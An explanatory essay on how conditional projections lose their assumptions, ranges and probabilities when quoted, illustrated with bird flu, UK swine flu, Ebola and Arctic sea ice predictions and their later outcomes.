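# Climate and pandemic headline figures quoted without their conditions, and what they teach about AI forecasts

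## What a conditional projection is and how its conditions get lost

A conditional projection states what would happen if certain assumptions held, without claiming that they will. An epidemiologist might calculate how many people would die of a new virus if nobody changed their behaviour, and a climate scientist how much the planet would warm if emissions stayed at their present rate. Governments use such figures to compare courses of action. The "2.2 million deaths" of March 2020 and the "twelve years" that campaigners took from a 2018 climate report began as conditional projections but circulated widely without their conditions. A detached figure is a number that people repeat in public without the assumption, range, denominator or probability that gave it its meaning.

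### Projections, forecasts and scenarios

A forecast is a statement of what the forecaster expects to happen, all things considered. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) describes forecasters as trying to predict "what will happen" and scenario modellers as trying to capture "what would happen if" events took a particular course.

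Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* that forecasts and projections both rest on assumptions. A forecaster makes assumptions about how people and governments will behave, and includes the uncertainty about them in a single set of probabilities for what will happen. A modeller making a projection fixes one or two assumptions and calculates the result for each. The result may include probabilities, such as a 95 percent chance that deaths will fall within a certain range if there is no vaccine, but modellers usually give no probability for the assumption itself.

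A scenario is a consistent set of assumptions about the future. Modellers use scenarios to explore consequences and do not necessarily think them likely. CDC's *Practical Modeling Concepts for Public Health* (2026), from the US public health agency, explains scenario models as answers to "what if" questions, such as what happens if vaccine coverage is better or worse. The IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, likewise uses baseline scenarios in which governments adopt no climate policies beyond those already enacted. The IPCC (2014) glossary calls these "counterfactual constructions" and states that they are not meant as predictions.

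An invented example shows how far apart the figures can lie. A new virus reaches a country. Modellers calculate that it will kill 100,000 people if the government does nothing and 10,000 if the government acts, and they put the chance that it will act at 90 percent. The expected toll is then

0.9 × 10,000 + 0.1 × 100,000 = 9,000 + 10,000 = 19,000.

The figures of 100,000 deaths without action and 10,000 with it are conditional projections. The full forecast is a 90 percent chance of 10,000 deaths and a 10 percent chance of 100,000, which averages 19,000. A newspaper that prints "virus to kill 100,000" copies the number correctly but overstates what the modellers expect about fivefold. A minister deciding whether to act has little use for the average, because it doesn't show the difference between the two projections, which is 90,000 deaths. The average also depends on a guess about politics.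 If the chance of action were 50 percent, the expected toll would be 55,000, even though nothing about the virus had changed.

Runge and colleagues say more generally that a set of scenarios becomes a forecast once it covers the important uncertainties and somebody states how likely each scenario is. Often nobody states the likelihoods. The emissions scenarios behind the IPCC's recent assessments came without them, so a reader who treats one of those scenarios as the official expectation is adding a probability that the scientists did not give.

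Governments also plan with a reasonable worst case, a severe but plausible outcome that they prepare for but don't expect. Under British guidance in the evidence of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials should describe a "challenging yet plausible" version of each risk. The Cabinet Office, which keeps Britain's public register of national risks, says such a scenario is "not a prediction of what is most likely to happen". For a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) assumes that half the population falls ill, and puts the likelihood at 5 to 25 percent over five years. It would be false to report that the government expects half the country to fall ill, because the scenario is unlikely even at the top of that range.

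Scientists have not used these words consistently. Gerlee, Thorén and Saxne Jöud (2024), in *Evaluation and communication of pandemic scenarios*, write that early in the Covid-19 pandemic people often used "prediction", "scenario" and "forecast" interchangeably. At a workshop recorded in *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, the Imperial College modeller Marc Baguelin reserved "projection" for extrapolations in which present conditions continue and "scenario" for those in which they change. A journalist who asked two modelling groups for their projections could therefore get two different kinds of number.

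### What a number can lose

A figure can lose five things on its way from a technical report to a headline:

- The policy assumption: "100,000 deaths if nobody acts" becomes "100,000 deaths".
- The range: "between 20,000 and 200,000" becomes "200,000", or "up to 200,000".
- The denominator: "2 percent of diagnosed patients die" becomes "2 percent die", and readers apply it to everyone infected.
- The probability: "a one in ten chance of 100,000 deaths" becomes a plain warning of 100,000 deaths.
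- The meaning of the date: the year when a threshold would be crossed at the present rate becomes the year after which action is useless.

Conditions get lost partly for lack of space and partly because of sensible-sounding advice on how to get a warning heard. The World Economic Forum's *How to get better at making warnings* blames experts for the neglect of their pandemic warnings before 2020 and tells them to ban "could", "might" and "possibly" from their vocabulary. It also gives "if nothing is done" as an example of vague language, though it objects only to the grammar. It argues that readers take a threat seriously when they can picture it, and that people tend to judge a detailed event more likely than a general one. The article also recommends stating probabilities and updating them, and an expert who forgets this part while following the rest will produce figures detached from their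 conditions.

Persuasion can shape a projection even earlier, when modellers and officials choose a handful of scenarios from an infinite number. Their choice strongly influences what the public hears. Gerlee and colleagues note that in the spring of 2020, many governments showed the public projected hospital admissions with and without social distancing to win support for distancing.

### How people read probabilities and ranges

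Readers can misunderstand a projection's conditions even when they are quoted with it. In *Communicating Uncertain Climate Futures*, Craig, Taylor and colleagues (2025) examined 17 earlier reviews of research on risk communication, 12 of them about health, and found that both laypeople and scientists struggle with probabilities. Doctors and medical students commonly overestimated the probabilities attached to diagnostic tests. People often misunderstood confidence intervals. When given the chance of an event within some period, they also took the risk to be greatest at the end of it. A reader who does this could easily take "a 10 percent chance by 2030" to mean that the event is due in 2030.

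Readers attend to the top number of a ratio and neglect the bottom one, so they find 1 in 10 and 2 in 10 easier to compare than 1 in 10 and 1 in 5. Results varied, but two of the reviews agreed that a common denominator helps. In most of the research, words worked less well than numbers. In one case, experts assigned the word "common" a figure of 58.7 percent, while laypeople's estimates ranged from 10 to 100 percent. Craig and colleagues suggest giving the word and the number together.

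The findings on ranges are more mixed. In the studies of healthcare choices that one of the reviews covered, researchers mostly presented a risk as a single figure with no range. Readers can infer some uncertainty from a single figure, and weather research indicates that they understand a forecast better when it includes probabilities. But in a study of British organisations whose work touches on climate, 79 percent of participants said probability estimates hindered their understanding of maps.

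Experts may also fear losing trust if they admit uncertainty, though the loss appears to be small. According to *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a verbal caveat such as "there is some uncertainty around this estimate" can cause more distrust than a numerical range, and a narrow range may be received better than a wide one. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* cites studies in which stating statistical uncertainty slightly lowered people's confidence in the number but may not have lowered their trust in its source.

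This research supports stating ranges, denominators and probabilities, but it offers less guidance on the policy assumption. Craig and colleagues group their findings under understanding of probability, presentation, framing, and the process of communication. None of these themes is how readers handle an "if" clause. Most of the studies come from North America and Europe, and their designs differ too much to pool the results.

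### Warnings that prevent what they warn of

A self-defeating projection is a warning that prompts people to prevent what it predicts. Van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021), in *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic*, compare it to a doctor telling a patient that he will probably die of a heart attack within ten years if he goes on smoking, drinking and avoiding exercise. The patient changes his habits and survives. In the invented epidemic, suppose that publishing the 100,000 figure raises the chance of government action from 50 to 90 percent. The expected toll then falls from 55,000 to 19,000.

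Van Basshuysen and colleagues stress that a conditional projection does not become inaccurate when policy prevents its condition from being met. "If nobody acts, 100,000 will die" can still be true of a country that acted and had 10,000 deaths, but without the condition, "100,000 will die" is false. Critics who later call it a failed prediction are right about the version they heard, and some go on to doubt that the threat was ever serious.

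This defence protects bad projections as well as good ones. Suppose the government acts and 10,000 people die. Without the measures, the virus might have killed 100,000 people, in which case they saved 90,000 lives, or it might have killed 15,000, in which case they saved 5,000 at great expense. The observed toll is the same either way, so on its own it gives little reason to favour one explanation over the other. People may also have kept their distance voluntarily, before any order and for reasons unrelated to the model. The philosopher of science Eric Winsberg grants that nobody can find a place where behaviour did not change spontaneously, and calls that fact "extremely convenient" for the modellers.

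Winsberg thinks the question is difficult but not hopeless, and proposes using places that took milder measures as controls. He reads such comparisons as showing that some prominent Covid-19 projections were too pessimistic about both the pace and the total number of deaths. These comparisons are less reliable the more the places differ in other ways. They also test projections that assume mild measures more directly than projections that assume no measures and no change in behaviour.

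Another check is to compare the outcome with the projection for what was done, since modellers who publish a figure for inaction often publish one for action too. If the invented government took exactly the measures in the model and 1,000 people died where the modellers had calculated 10,000, their figure of 100,000 deaths without action would also look doubtful. A good match would be reassuring but could not prove the figure for inaction right.

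A more thorough method is to replace the assumed inputs with the real ones. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues did this in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* for 17 projections of global temperature, the oldest from 1970. A climate projection can miss because the physics is wrong or because the modeller guessed wrongly about future emissions. When the researchers simply compared temperatures over time, 10 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. They then divided the warming by the change in forcing (the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other human influences trap) and scaled the result to a doubling of carbon dioxide. This measures how strongly the climate responds, largely independent of the guess about emissions, and on this measure 14 of the 17 were consistent. The analysis also showed that several models from the 1970s came close to the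 real temperatures partly by luck, because they overstated the climate's response but left out every influence except carbon dioxide, and the two errors roughly cancelled.

Scenario errors can also be separated from model errors in epidemics, but it is harder. Howerton and colleagues examined projections from the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, in which several teams ran the same scenarios. They discarded the weeks after an unforeseen variant had taken over, then kept the scenarios closest to what had happened with vaccination and the variants. Only 31 percent of the scenario-weeks were left as a fair test of the models. In the rest, a miss might reflect the scenario as much as the model. Gerlee and colleagues add that the separation needs records that may not exist, such as how much distancing people really did. Rerunning the original model can't settle the matter either, because its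 reliability is what is being disputed.

Researchers still disagree about whether a warning that was wrong but useful counts as a success. Gerlee and colleagues hold that a projection meant to encourage distancing has fulfilled its purpose if people keep their distance, however far the outcome is from the projected figure, though they warn that concealed assumptions may erode trust in the long run. Winsberg objects that changes in behaviour have downsides, and that the public needs accurate models to judge whether the changes are worth making. A modeller who exaggerates to produce the right behaviour has already decided what that behaviour is. Van Basshuysen and colleagues would count a model's good influence in its favour afterwards, but they too reject building a model to influence people. Their rule for building models is "no wishful modelling".

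## Death warnings for bird flu, swine flu and Ebola, 2004 to 2014

Between 2004 and 2014, health officials published very large figures for possible deaths from bird flu and swine flu and possible cases of Ebola. The actual numbers were far lower, and critics accused the officials of exaggerating. Part of the gap arose because the figures were quoted without their conditions, but some of the assumptions behind them were also wrong.

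### Bird flu

The H5N1 strain of bird flu first infected people in Hong Kong in 1997, when six of the 18 patients died. In late 2003 it began to infect and kill people in Asia again. Most patients had been in close contact with infected birds, and the virus did not pass easily from one person to another. Scientists feared that it would change and start a pandemic.

The WHO took its estimate of 2 million to 7.4 million deaths worldwide from a CDC study. In *Ten things you need to know about pandemic influenza*, the WHO explained that the estimate assumed a comparatively mild virus, like the one of 1957, and called the range a "useful and plausible planning target".

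Other experts assumed a worse pandemic. CIDRAP News reported in *Scale of flu pandemic not predictable, WHO says* (2004) that Shigeru Omi, the WHO's director for the Western Pacific, had spoken of up to 100 million deaths. Michael Osterholm, a disease expert at the University of Minnesota, went as high as 177 million. The researcher Henry Niman reached a billion by assuming that a pandemic would have the same death rate as recent confirmed cases, 72 percent. Klaus Stöhr, head of the WHO's influenza programme, rejected Niman's figure because doctors might have missed milder cases. In December 2004 the WHO said that nobody could confidently narrow the range before a pandemic began, but that 2 to 7 million people would die "even in the best case scenarios".

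On 29 September 2005 David Nabarro, a WHO official whom the United Nations had just appointed to coordinate its work on bird flu, spoke to reporters in New York. According to the United Nations' *Press Conference by UN System Senior Coordinator for Avian, Human Influenza* (2005), he told them he was not "at liberty to give you a prediction on numbers", and then said deaths "could be anything from 5 to 150 million". He said prevention and preparedness work over the next few months would decide which end of the range the world approached.

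CIDRAP News (2005), relying on a Reuters report, wrote the same day that Nabarro had "predicted" 5 to 150 million deaths, although he had declined to make a prediction. The news story reproduced in the University of Oxford's *Bird flu 'could kill 150m people'* gave the full range in its first sentence but only the upper figure in its headline.

The next day the WHO's influenza spokesman, Dick Thompson, told reporters in Geneva that 2 to 7.4 million deaths was "the most reasoned position" and that he didn't expect Nabarro to repeat himself. He also conceded that "all of this is guesswork", according to a Reuters story published in Dawn as *WHO backs away from forecast of 150m flu deaths*. Laurance (2005) noted in *WHO tries to play down expert warning of 150 million deaths* that Thompson never called the higher figure wrong, or even implausible.

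Nabarro gave no calculation for his range. In ABC News' *How Many People Could Bird Flu Kill?* (2005), the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch offered one for the upper end. The 1918 pandemic killed perhaps 50 million people, and a similar share of the much larger 2005 population would be roughly 150 million. If Nabarro reasoned the same way, the two agencies' figures were compatible, because the WHO's assumed a virus like that of 1957 and his upper figure assumed one like that of 1918. Neither figure came with a probability. A newspaper reader who saw 150 million one day and 7.4 million the next had no way of knowing this, and could reasonably conclude that someone had made a mistake.

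Both sides also described their own figures misleadingly. Nabarro presented the gap between 5 and 150 million as the difference that preparation would make, but if Lipsitch was right about where the range came from, much of the gap depended on the virus. The WHO presented the same numbers as its best case in December 2004 and as a "reasonable working forecast" ten months later. *A Flu Pandemic Today Could Kill As Many As 80 Million People*, in Scientific American, reported a later estimate that allowed for modern conditions. It was about half of Nabarro's maximum, though the Imperial College epidemiologist Neil Ferguson thought it might be optimistic.

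H5N1 has not caused a pandemic, though it has infected more than 860 people and killed over half of them, according to *Pandemic Influenza (Human)* from UNDRR, the UN's disaster-risk office. The death ranges remain untested because they applied only if a pandemic began. Nabarro's statement about timing is easier to judge. He told the reporters in New York that he was "almost certain" there would be another pandemic soon, but called it only "very likely" that H5N1 itself would spread among people. By the spring of 2006, in an interview published in Multinational Monitor as *Preventing Pandemic*, he declined to give any odds for H5N1 or any size for a pandemic.

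Governments spent heavily on preparation in these months, but it is hard to tell how much the 150 million figure influenced this. Donors meeting in Beijing in January 2006 promised about $1.9 billion in grants and loans. The US Senate had already added $3.9 billion for flu to a defence bill, and RFE/RL's *Concern Mounts Over Possible Flu Pandemic* (2005) reported that it did so after health officials briefed senators in private.

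### Britain's 65,000 swine flu deaths

The next pandemic came from a different virus, an H1N1 strain known as swine flu, which health authorities identified in Mexico and the United States in April 2009. Britain had prepared for something much worse. Dame Deirdre Hine, a former chief medical officer for Wales, led the official review of the response. In *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic*, Hine (2010) explains that the existing plan covered scenarios up to a reasonable worst case in which half the population fell ill and 2.5 percent of the sick died, about 750,000 people.

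At the end of June 2009 the government's scientific advisers asked their modelling group for new figures, and England's chief medical officer, Sir Liam Donaldson, presented them on 16 July. The modellers had used three values for the clinical attack rate, the share of the population that falls ill, and two for the case fatality rate, here the share of those people who die. Walsh (2009), in *Time for concern, not panic*, a BBC blog post written that evening, reported all six results:

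| | 5% fall ill | 10% fall ill | 30% fall ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of them die | 3,100 | 6,200 | 19,000 |
| 0.35% of them die | 11,000 | 22,000 | 65,000 |

Each total is the population, about 62 million, multiplied by the two rates. The largest is

62,000,000 × 0.30 × 0.0035 = 65,100.

Walsh told his readers that these were planning assumptions, not predictions, that 65,000 looked "extraordinarily high", and that headline writers would choose it anyway. The next day the trade magazine Management in Practice ran the headline *Swine flu death toll in UK "could reach 65,000"* (2009). By then, 29 people had died in England and Scotland. Hine found that Donaldson had taken great care to explain the figures and that a number of journalists had reported them responsibly, but that the public still got the impression that the government was "predicting" 65,000 deaths.

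By 18 March 2010 officials had recorded 457 deaths in the United Kingdom. The headline figure was about 140 times too high, but printing the whole grid would not have solved the problem, because even its smallest total was nearly seven times too high. *Mortality from pandemic A/H1N1 2009 influenza in England* (Donaldson, Rutter and colleagues, 2009) covered every reported death up to 8 November 2009. It estimated that about 1 percent of England's population had fallen ill by then, with the second wave still under way, and that 0.026 percent of the sick had died. Doctors may have missed some deaths, but the modellers' lower fatality rate was still about four times this estimate, and their higher one about thirteen times.

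Swine flu's fatality rate was hard to estimate, largely because many cases went uncounted. Most early estimates, which ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 percent, included only laboratory-confirmed cases. Many people with swine flu never saw a doctor or had a test, and leaving them out made the disease look deadlier than it was. Just before Donaldson's briefing, researchers warned in Imperial College London's *Flu mortality formula is potentially misleading, say scientists* (2009), dated 15 July, that a standard calculation could mislead health planners by overestimating or underestimating deaths.

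Hine thought the British response was "proportionate and effective" overall, but that ministers had expected too much of modelling at the start. They wanted to know early how bad the pandemic would be, and a model's precise-looking numbers seemed to provide the answer, but Hine wrote that modellers are not "court astrologers". They could not know the fatality rate until they knew how many people had caught the virus. Mild infections went unnoticed, and an unexpectedly large number of people already had some immunity. Once data from the first wave had come in, the modellers' forecasts of the second were very accurate, but the government never used those forecasts in public and kept talking about planning assumptions.

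These assumptions improved. The UK government's *Swine Flu Guidance for Planners*, issued on 22 October 2009, cut the worst-case attack rate from 30 to 12 percent and put further deaths at no more than 1,000. About 320 more people died between the end of October and the following March.

Hine also objected to the phrase "reasonable worst case". Each input might be a reasonable worst case on its own, but the more of them a scenario combines, the less likely it becomes. Suppose there is a one in ten chance of a very high attack rate and, independently, a one in ten chance of a very high fatality rate. The chance of both is one in a hundred, which few people would call reasonable. Hine recommended that the health departments reconsider the term, which British officials still use, and that the government's scientific advisers publish their forecasts regularly, so that no single set of figures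 would be such big news. A committee of MPs added in 2011 that the government should give the public a "most probable scenario". PharmaTimes' *Swine flu* (2011) reported that the committee accepted that the figure of 65,000 deaths had been useful to emergency services. Some regions had struggled in May 2009 to plan for 55,000 deaths, but by August every region had planned for 65,000.

The response became a scandal mainly because of its cost. Marsden and Conway (2010), in *Swine flu outbreak cost UK £1.2bn*, put the cost at £1.24 billion and reported that England had more than 20 million unused vaccine doses. A campaigner for the TaxPayers' Alliance, a group that opposes government waste, called the response a "hugely expensive farce". Hine replied that it had probably saved the lives of children and other young people, though she could not say how many.

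The 65,000 figure can't explain most of this bill. Britain had spent £654 million of the total on preparing for a pandemic, and it had announced agreements for up to 90 million doses of vaccine in May 2009, two months before Donaldson's briefing. The manufacturer GlaxoSmithKline had also refused a clause that would have let the government cancel part of its order. The older plan for a much deadlier virus probably influenced the spending more than the headline figure did. Some people who spoke to Hine said officials had found it difficult to switch from that plan to a more proportionate one.

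### The American figure and the worldwide toll

In August 2009 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts, described a "plausible scenario" for the United States in which 30 to 50 percent of the population caught swine flu and 30,000 to 90,000 people died. The council called it a planning scenario, not a prediction. Thomas Frieden, the director of the CDC, said within days that he did not expect so many deaths unless the virus changed. The CDC later estimated that the pandemic killed about 12,500 Americans in its first year, with a range of roughly 8,900 to 18,300.

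Laboratories around the world confirmed about 18,500 deaths from swine flu, a number often quoted by people who thought the alarm absurd. The true toll was probably many times higher, since most of those who died never had a test. In 2012 Fatimah Dawood and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* that between 151,700 and 575,400 people had died in the virus's first year, about 80 percent of them younger than 65. Even the top of that range was well below the 2 million deaths that the WHO had presented in 2004 as the least the world could expect from a pandemic.

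### The charge of false alarm

Some politicians concluded that the WHO had exaggerated the threat to benefit drug companies. In December 2009 Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor and member of the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, called for an inquiry into "faked pandemics". In his report for the assembly in June 2010, the British MP Paul Flynn accused the WHO and national governments of wasting public money and frightening people without good reason, and complained that the WHO would not say who had advised it.

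The same month, Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter published an investigation in the BMJ, a British medical journal. They reported that scientists who had helped write the WHO's 2004 guidance on pandemic drugs had also done paid work for Roche and GlaxoSmithKline, which made such drugs. The WHO had not disclosed these ties. It was also keeping secret the names of most members of the emergency committee that advised its director-general, Margaret Chan, during the pandemic.

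Critics also accused the WHO of changing the definition of a pandemic. Until May 2009, one of its web pages described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". The WHO removed these words a few weeks before Chan declared a pandemic on 11 June. It replied that the phrase had never been part of the formal definition, which depended on how far a virus had spread, not on how many people it killed. Chan described the pandemic as moderate when she declared it. But people had learned from the WHO's own public information to expect mass death from a pandemic, so many of them took the declaration as a forecast of deaths, although to specialists it meant only that the virus had spread widely.

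Chan denied that commercial interests had ever influenced her decisions. In May 2011 an outside committee led by Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine, reported that it had found no evidence of wrongdoing by the WHO and that no critic had produced direct evidence of commercial influence on a decision. But it faulted the WHO for the secrecy around the emergency committee, its handling of conflicts of interest and its lack of a consistent measure of severity. The WHO should have disclosed the payments that Cohen and Carter uncovered. They show that some advisers had a reason to favour stockpiling, but they don't show that the WHO declared a pandemic to sell drugs.

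### Ebola

In September 2014 an Ebola epidemic was growing rapidly in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. On 23 September Martin Meltzer and colleagues at the CDC published a projection that Liberia and Sierra Leone would report about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015 if there were no additional interventions and people did not change their behaviour. They believed that officials were missing many patients, so they multiplied this figure by 2.5 to get 1.4 million.

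The 1.4 million depended on the epidemic keeping up its pace for almost five months. The modellers had fitted their calculation to cases reported up to late August, when cases in Liberia were doubling every 15 to 20 days. Between 28 August and 20 January, cases would multiply about 150-fold if they doubled every 20 days and about 800-fold if they doubled every 15. A small error in the growth rate, or a modest change in how people cared for the sick and buried the dead, would have greatly altered the result.

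Meltzer and colleagues also projected that the epidemic would be almost over by 20 January if, by late December, about 70 percent of patients were in treatment units or other places where they were unlikely to infect anybody. Newspapers gave more prominence to the 1.4 million figure, though many called it a worst case.

By 20 January 2015 Liberia and Sierra Leone had reported about 19,000 cases. The projection of 550,000 was nearly 30 times as high, and it is the right figure to compare because it also leaves out undetected patients. Over the whole epidemic, Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone reported about 28,600 cases and 11,300 deaths. Critics often compared this total with the projection of 1.4 million, although that figure included unreported cases.

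The CDC defended the number as an estimate of the harm that inaction would cause. Frieden said on the day of publication that he did not expect the worst case to happen, because governments were already acting. In 2016 CDC modellers acknowledged that they had found it difficult to communicate their assumptions, but maintained that officials had used the estimates to make key decisions about the response.

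The defence is right that the projection's condition did not hold, since both aid and behaviour changed greatly after August. It is much weaker as evidence that the projection itself prevented a catastrophe. President Obama had announced the deployment of some 3,000 American troops a week before the CDC published its figures. New cases in Liberia began to fall in the autumn, before most of the treatment units the troops were building had opened. The eleven units the American military built treated 28 Ebola patients in total, according to a *New York Times* report of April 2015. Liberians had begun to isolate the sick and bury the dead more safely, and other treatment centres had opened, so the projection's assumption of unchanged behaviour had failed before the largest American measures could take effect.

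## Predictions of an ice-free Arctic summer, 2007 to 2026

The CDC's Ebola projection assumed that cases would keep multiplying at their recent rate. Several predictions about Arctic sea ice rested on a similar assumption. After a record melt in 2007, a few scientists extrapolated from the recent losses and calculated that the summer ice could be almost gone between 2012 and 2016. Al Gore, the former US vice president, repeated the earliest dates to large audiences with fewer qualifiers. The summer ice has not disappeared, and opponents of climate policy still quote the dates.

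Scientists usually call the Arctic Ocean "ice-free" if it has less than 1 million square kilometres of ice in September, the month of its yearly low. This is about the area of Egypt, so an "ice-free" ocean could still contain a lot of ice. The threshold is above zero because thick ice north of Greenland and Canada will probably outlast the rest. Most projections are for the September average, which will fall below the threshold later than the first single day does. In all of them the ocean freezes again in winter.

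### Zwally, Maslowski and Wadhams

In early 2007 the IPCC projected that the Arctic's summer sea ice would disappear near the end of the century, according to Wang and Overland's *How Soon Will We See a Sea-Ice-Free Summer Arctic?* In September 2007 the ice shrank to 4.16 million square kilometres, almost 40 percent below its average for 1979 to 2000.

In December 2007 the NASA scientist Jay Zwally warned that if the ice kept shrinking "at this rate", late summer in the Arctic Ocean "could be nearly ice-free" by 2012. The Associated Press story that quoted him, printed in the Star-News (2007), also reported satellite data showing that the volume of late-summer ice had halved in four years. Another four years of equal losses would have left none. Elsewhere in the story, the reporter wrote that one scientist had speculated that the ice "would be gone in five years". This wording changed "could"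 to "would" and left out "nearly" and the condition "at this rate".

The same week, Wieslaw Maslowski, an oceanographer at the US Naval Postgraduate School, told a conference that the summer ice could be gone by 2013. He argued that climate models underestimated the heat that ocean currents carry into the Arctic, as Satterfield (2007) reported in *New Study on Arctic Sea Ice*. His team ran a detailed regional model of the ice and ocean on records of past weather, which let them reconstruct the ice's thickness in years when few instruments had measured it. Since there are no weather records for the future, the team got the date by extending the past trend in ice volume.

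Maslowski's dates and his confidence varied. In The Observer's *Meltdown in the Arctic is speeding up* (2008), he saw "a very clear indication" that summers would be ice-free in five years, though the newspaper excepted a few outcrops near Greenland and Canada. By the end of 2009 he had moved the date to 2020, according to Henig and Bank's *Palin vs. Gore Climate Showdown* (2009). In 2012 he and his colleagues published a date of 2016, plus or minus three years. They started from an ice volume of less than 9,000 cubic kilometres in the autumn of 2007 and calculated that it would last nine more years, which implies a loss of roughly 1,000 cubic kilometres a year. They acknowledged "high uncertainty" and presented the result as a lower bound on the date.

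Ahmed (2013) quoted this caveat in a Guardian blog post, but under the headline "US Navy predicts summer ice free Arctic by 2016". The post also implied that the date came from the team's new, more advanced model. When Pidcock (2013) checked the story in *Could Arctic summers be sea ice-free in three years' time?*, Maslowski told her that the date did not come from the new model and was not a US Navy prediction.

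Peter Wadhams, an ocean physicist at the University of Cambridge, was less guarded. He too extended a trend, and he told news outlets and a parliamentary committee that the ocean would be almost entirely free of ice by the summer of 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *Arguing over when the Arctic Ocean will be ice free*. In June 2016 he told the *Independent* that the ice might well fall below 1 million square kilometres that September.

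Most specialists expected the ice to last longer. In 2009, Mark Serreze of the US National Snow and Ice Data Center (NSIDC) called Gore's version of the early date "possible but not likely" and said, "We're sticking with 2030." In 2013 he told Pidcock that an ice-free summer by 2016 was "extremely unlikely", and still gave 2030 as the earliest date he thought realistic.

### Why the methods gave dates decades apart

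To extend a trend, a researcher measures how fast the ice has been shrinking and continues the line until it reaches zero. The answer depends heavily on what the researcher measures. Maslowski, Clement Kinney and colleagues (2012), in *The Future of Arctic Sea Ice*, estimated that between 1979 and 2002 the September ice lost about 16 percent of its extent but 44 percent of its thickness. Multiplying what remained of each gives

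0.84 × 0.56 = 0.47,

so the volume had fallen by about half. A line drawn through volume therefore reaches zero much sooner than a line drawn through extent. September extent was shrinking by 12 percent of its 1979–2000 average per decade in the records up to 2011. At that rate, the 60 percent that remained in 2007 would have lasted 50 years.

The starting year also matters. In the team's reconstruction, the ice thinned by 2.3 centimetres a year between 1979 and 2004, but by 11.8 centimetres a year if the trend starts in 1996. Ice two metres thick would last 87 years at the first rate and 17 at the second. Maslowski and colleagues stressed that such trends are highly uncertain.

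A straight-line forecast also assumes that the causes of past ice loss will keep removing ice at the same pace. Part of the loss in 2007 came from unusual winds that pushed ice out of the western Arctic and clear skies that let in more sunlight. Maslowski and colleagues cited research attributing about a third of the decline in extent over several decades to winds, and winds can change. Thin ice also regrows faster in winter than thick ice, because it insulates the water less. Even at the time, data from buoys in the ice suggested that the ice near the North Pole would be difficult to melt soon.

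A climate model instead uses physical equations to calculate how the air, ocean and ice respond as greenhouse gases increase. Researchers run many models, and often run the same model many times from slightly different starting conditions. The collection of runs is called an ensemble. Each run has its own sequence of warm and cool years, and its rate of ice loss can speed up or slow down. The runs reach their first ice-free summer in different years, so the ensemble gives a range of dates.

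James Overland and Muyin Wang compared three forecasting methods in *When will the summer Arctic be nearly sea ice free?* (2013). Extending the trend in ice volume gave a date of about 2020 or earlier. Assuming a few more sudden losses like those of 2007 and 2012, at random intervals, gave about 2030, plus or minus ten years. Climate models gave about 2040 at the earliest, and *Arctic nearly free of summer sea ice*, an account of the study by the US agency NOAA, put their median closer to 2060.

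Scientists had good reasons to distrust the models. The ice extents of 2007, 2008 and 2009 were below the entire range of the IPCC's model projections. In *A sea ice free summer Arctic within 30 years* (2012), Wang and Overland found that even in the next generation of models, most runs lost ice more slowly than satellites had observed. They selected the models that best matched the observations, started from the ice that remained after 2007, and projected an ice-free summer in the 2030s. Scientists who thought the IPCC's end-of-century date was too late were probably right, but that did not make extending a straight line through a decade of rapid loss more reliable than using the models.

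### Gore's speeches

In his 2006 film *An Inconvenient Truth*, Gore predicted that the summer ice would last another 50 to 70 years. On 10 December 2007, he cited two studies in his Nobel Peace Prize speech. One estimated that the summer ice could be completely gone in less than 22 years. The other, which US Navy researchers were about to present, warned that it could happen "in as little as 7 years". He added, "Seven years from now." The text of the speech, published by Common Dreams (2007), keeps "could" and "during summer" but replaces "nearly" with "completely".

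A year later, at the opening of a German museum, he said the entire north polar ice cap "may well be completely gone in 5 years". He does not mention summer in the surviving video, though Snopes says he may have qualified the claim before the recording starts. On 9 December 2009 he told the television channel MSNBC, without saying "could" or mentioning summer, that 40 percent of the ice cap had gone and that the rest was "expected to go completely within the next decade".

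Five days later, at the Copenhagen climate conference, Gore this time specified summer and added a probability. He said the figures were "fresh" and that Maslowski had inferred from some models a 75 percent chance of a completely ice-free ocean during some summer months within five to seven years. Maslowski told the London *Times* that he did not know where the figure came from and "would never try to estimate likelihood at anything as exact as this". He also said he had made clear that he meant nearly ice-free conditions. Gore's office then said Maslowski had used 75 percent as a "ballpark figure" in a conversation several years earlier.

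Gore turned a rough remark into a precise probability and attached it to a later date. But he did not invent the early date, and Maslowski had spoken almost as boldly in 2008. The website Climate Depot, in a post reproduced by National Review, found a Danish government handout from December 2009 that cited Maslowski for the prediction of a nearly ice-free autumn between 2011 and 2016. The handout supports Gore on the dates but does not include the 75 percent figure.

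### What the ice did

In September 2012, the year Zwally had named, the ice fell to a record low of about 3.4 million square kilometres, still more than three times the threshold. In 2013, Maslowski's first date, the minimum was about 5 million. In 2016, the date Wadhams and Maslowski both later gave, it was about 4.2 million. No year since 2012 has set a new record low. The minimum on 12 September 2026 was 4.60 million, tied for tenth lowest with 2008, 2010 and 2025, according to NSIDC's *Arctic sea ice minimum ties for tenth lowest* (2026).

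The ice has not recovered either. The past 20 years had the 20 lowest minima in the satellite record, which began in 1979. Thoman (2026), in *Arctic 2026 Sea Ice Minimum*, puts the typical minimum 34 percent below the average of the early 1980s. Yet he finds no significant trend since 2007, and in 15 of the 20 years the minimum was between 4.1 and 4.8 million square kilometres.

Thoman suggests two reasons for the slowdown. Slow variations in ocean and atmospheric circulation have probably offset some of the warming. Also, the ice that melts most easily, in the southern Arctic, is now mostly gone by early September, and the remaining ice is largely north of 76 degrees, where the season of strong sunshine is much shorter. In 2025 Mark England and colleagues reported in *Geophysical Research Letters* that similar pauses occur in about a fifth of climate model runs, even as greenhouse gases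 rise, and that this one could plausibly last another five to ten years. The slowdown is therefore compatible with the models, but few people expected it in 2012, when the models' main fault seemed to be that they underestimated the rate of ice loss.

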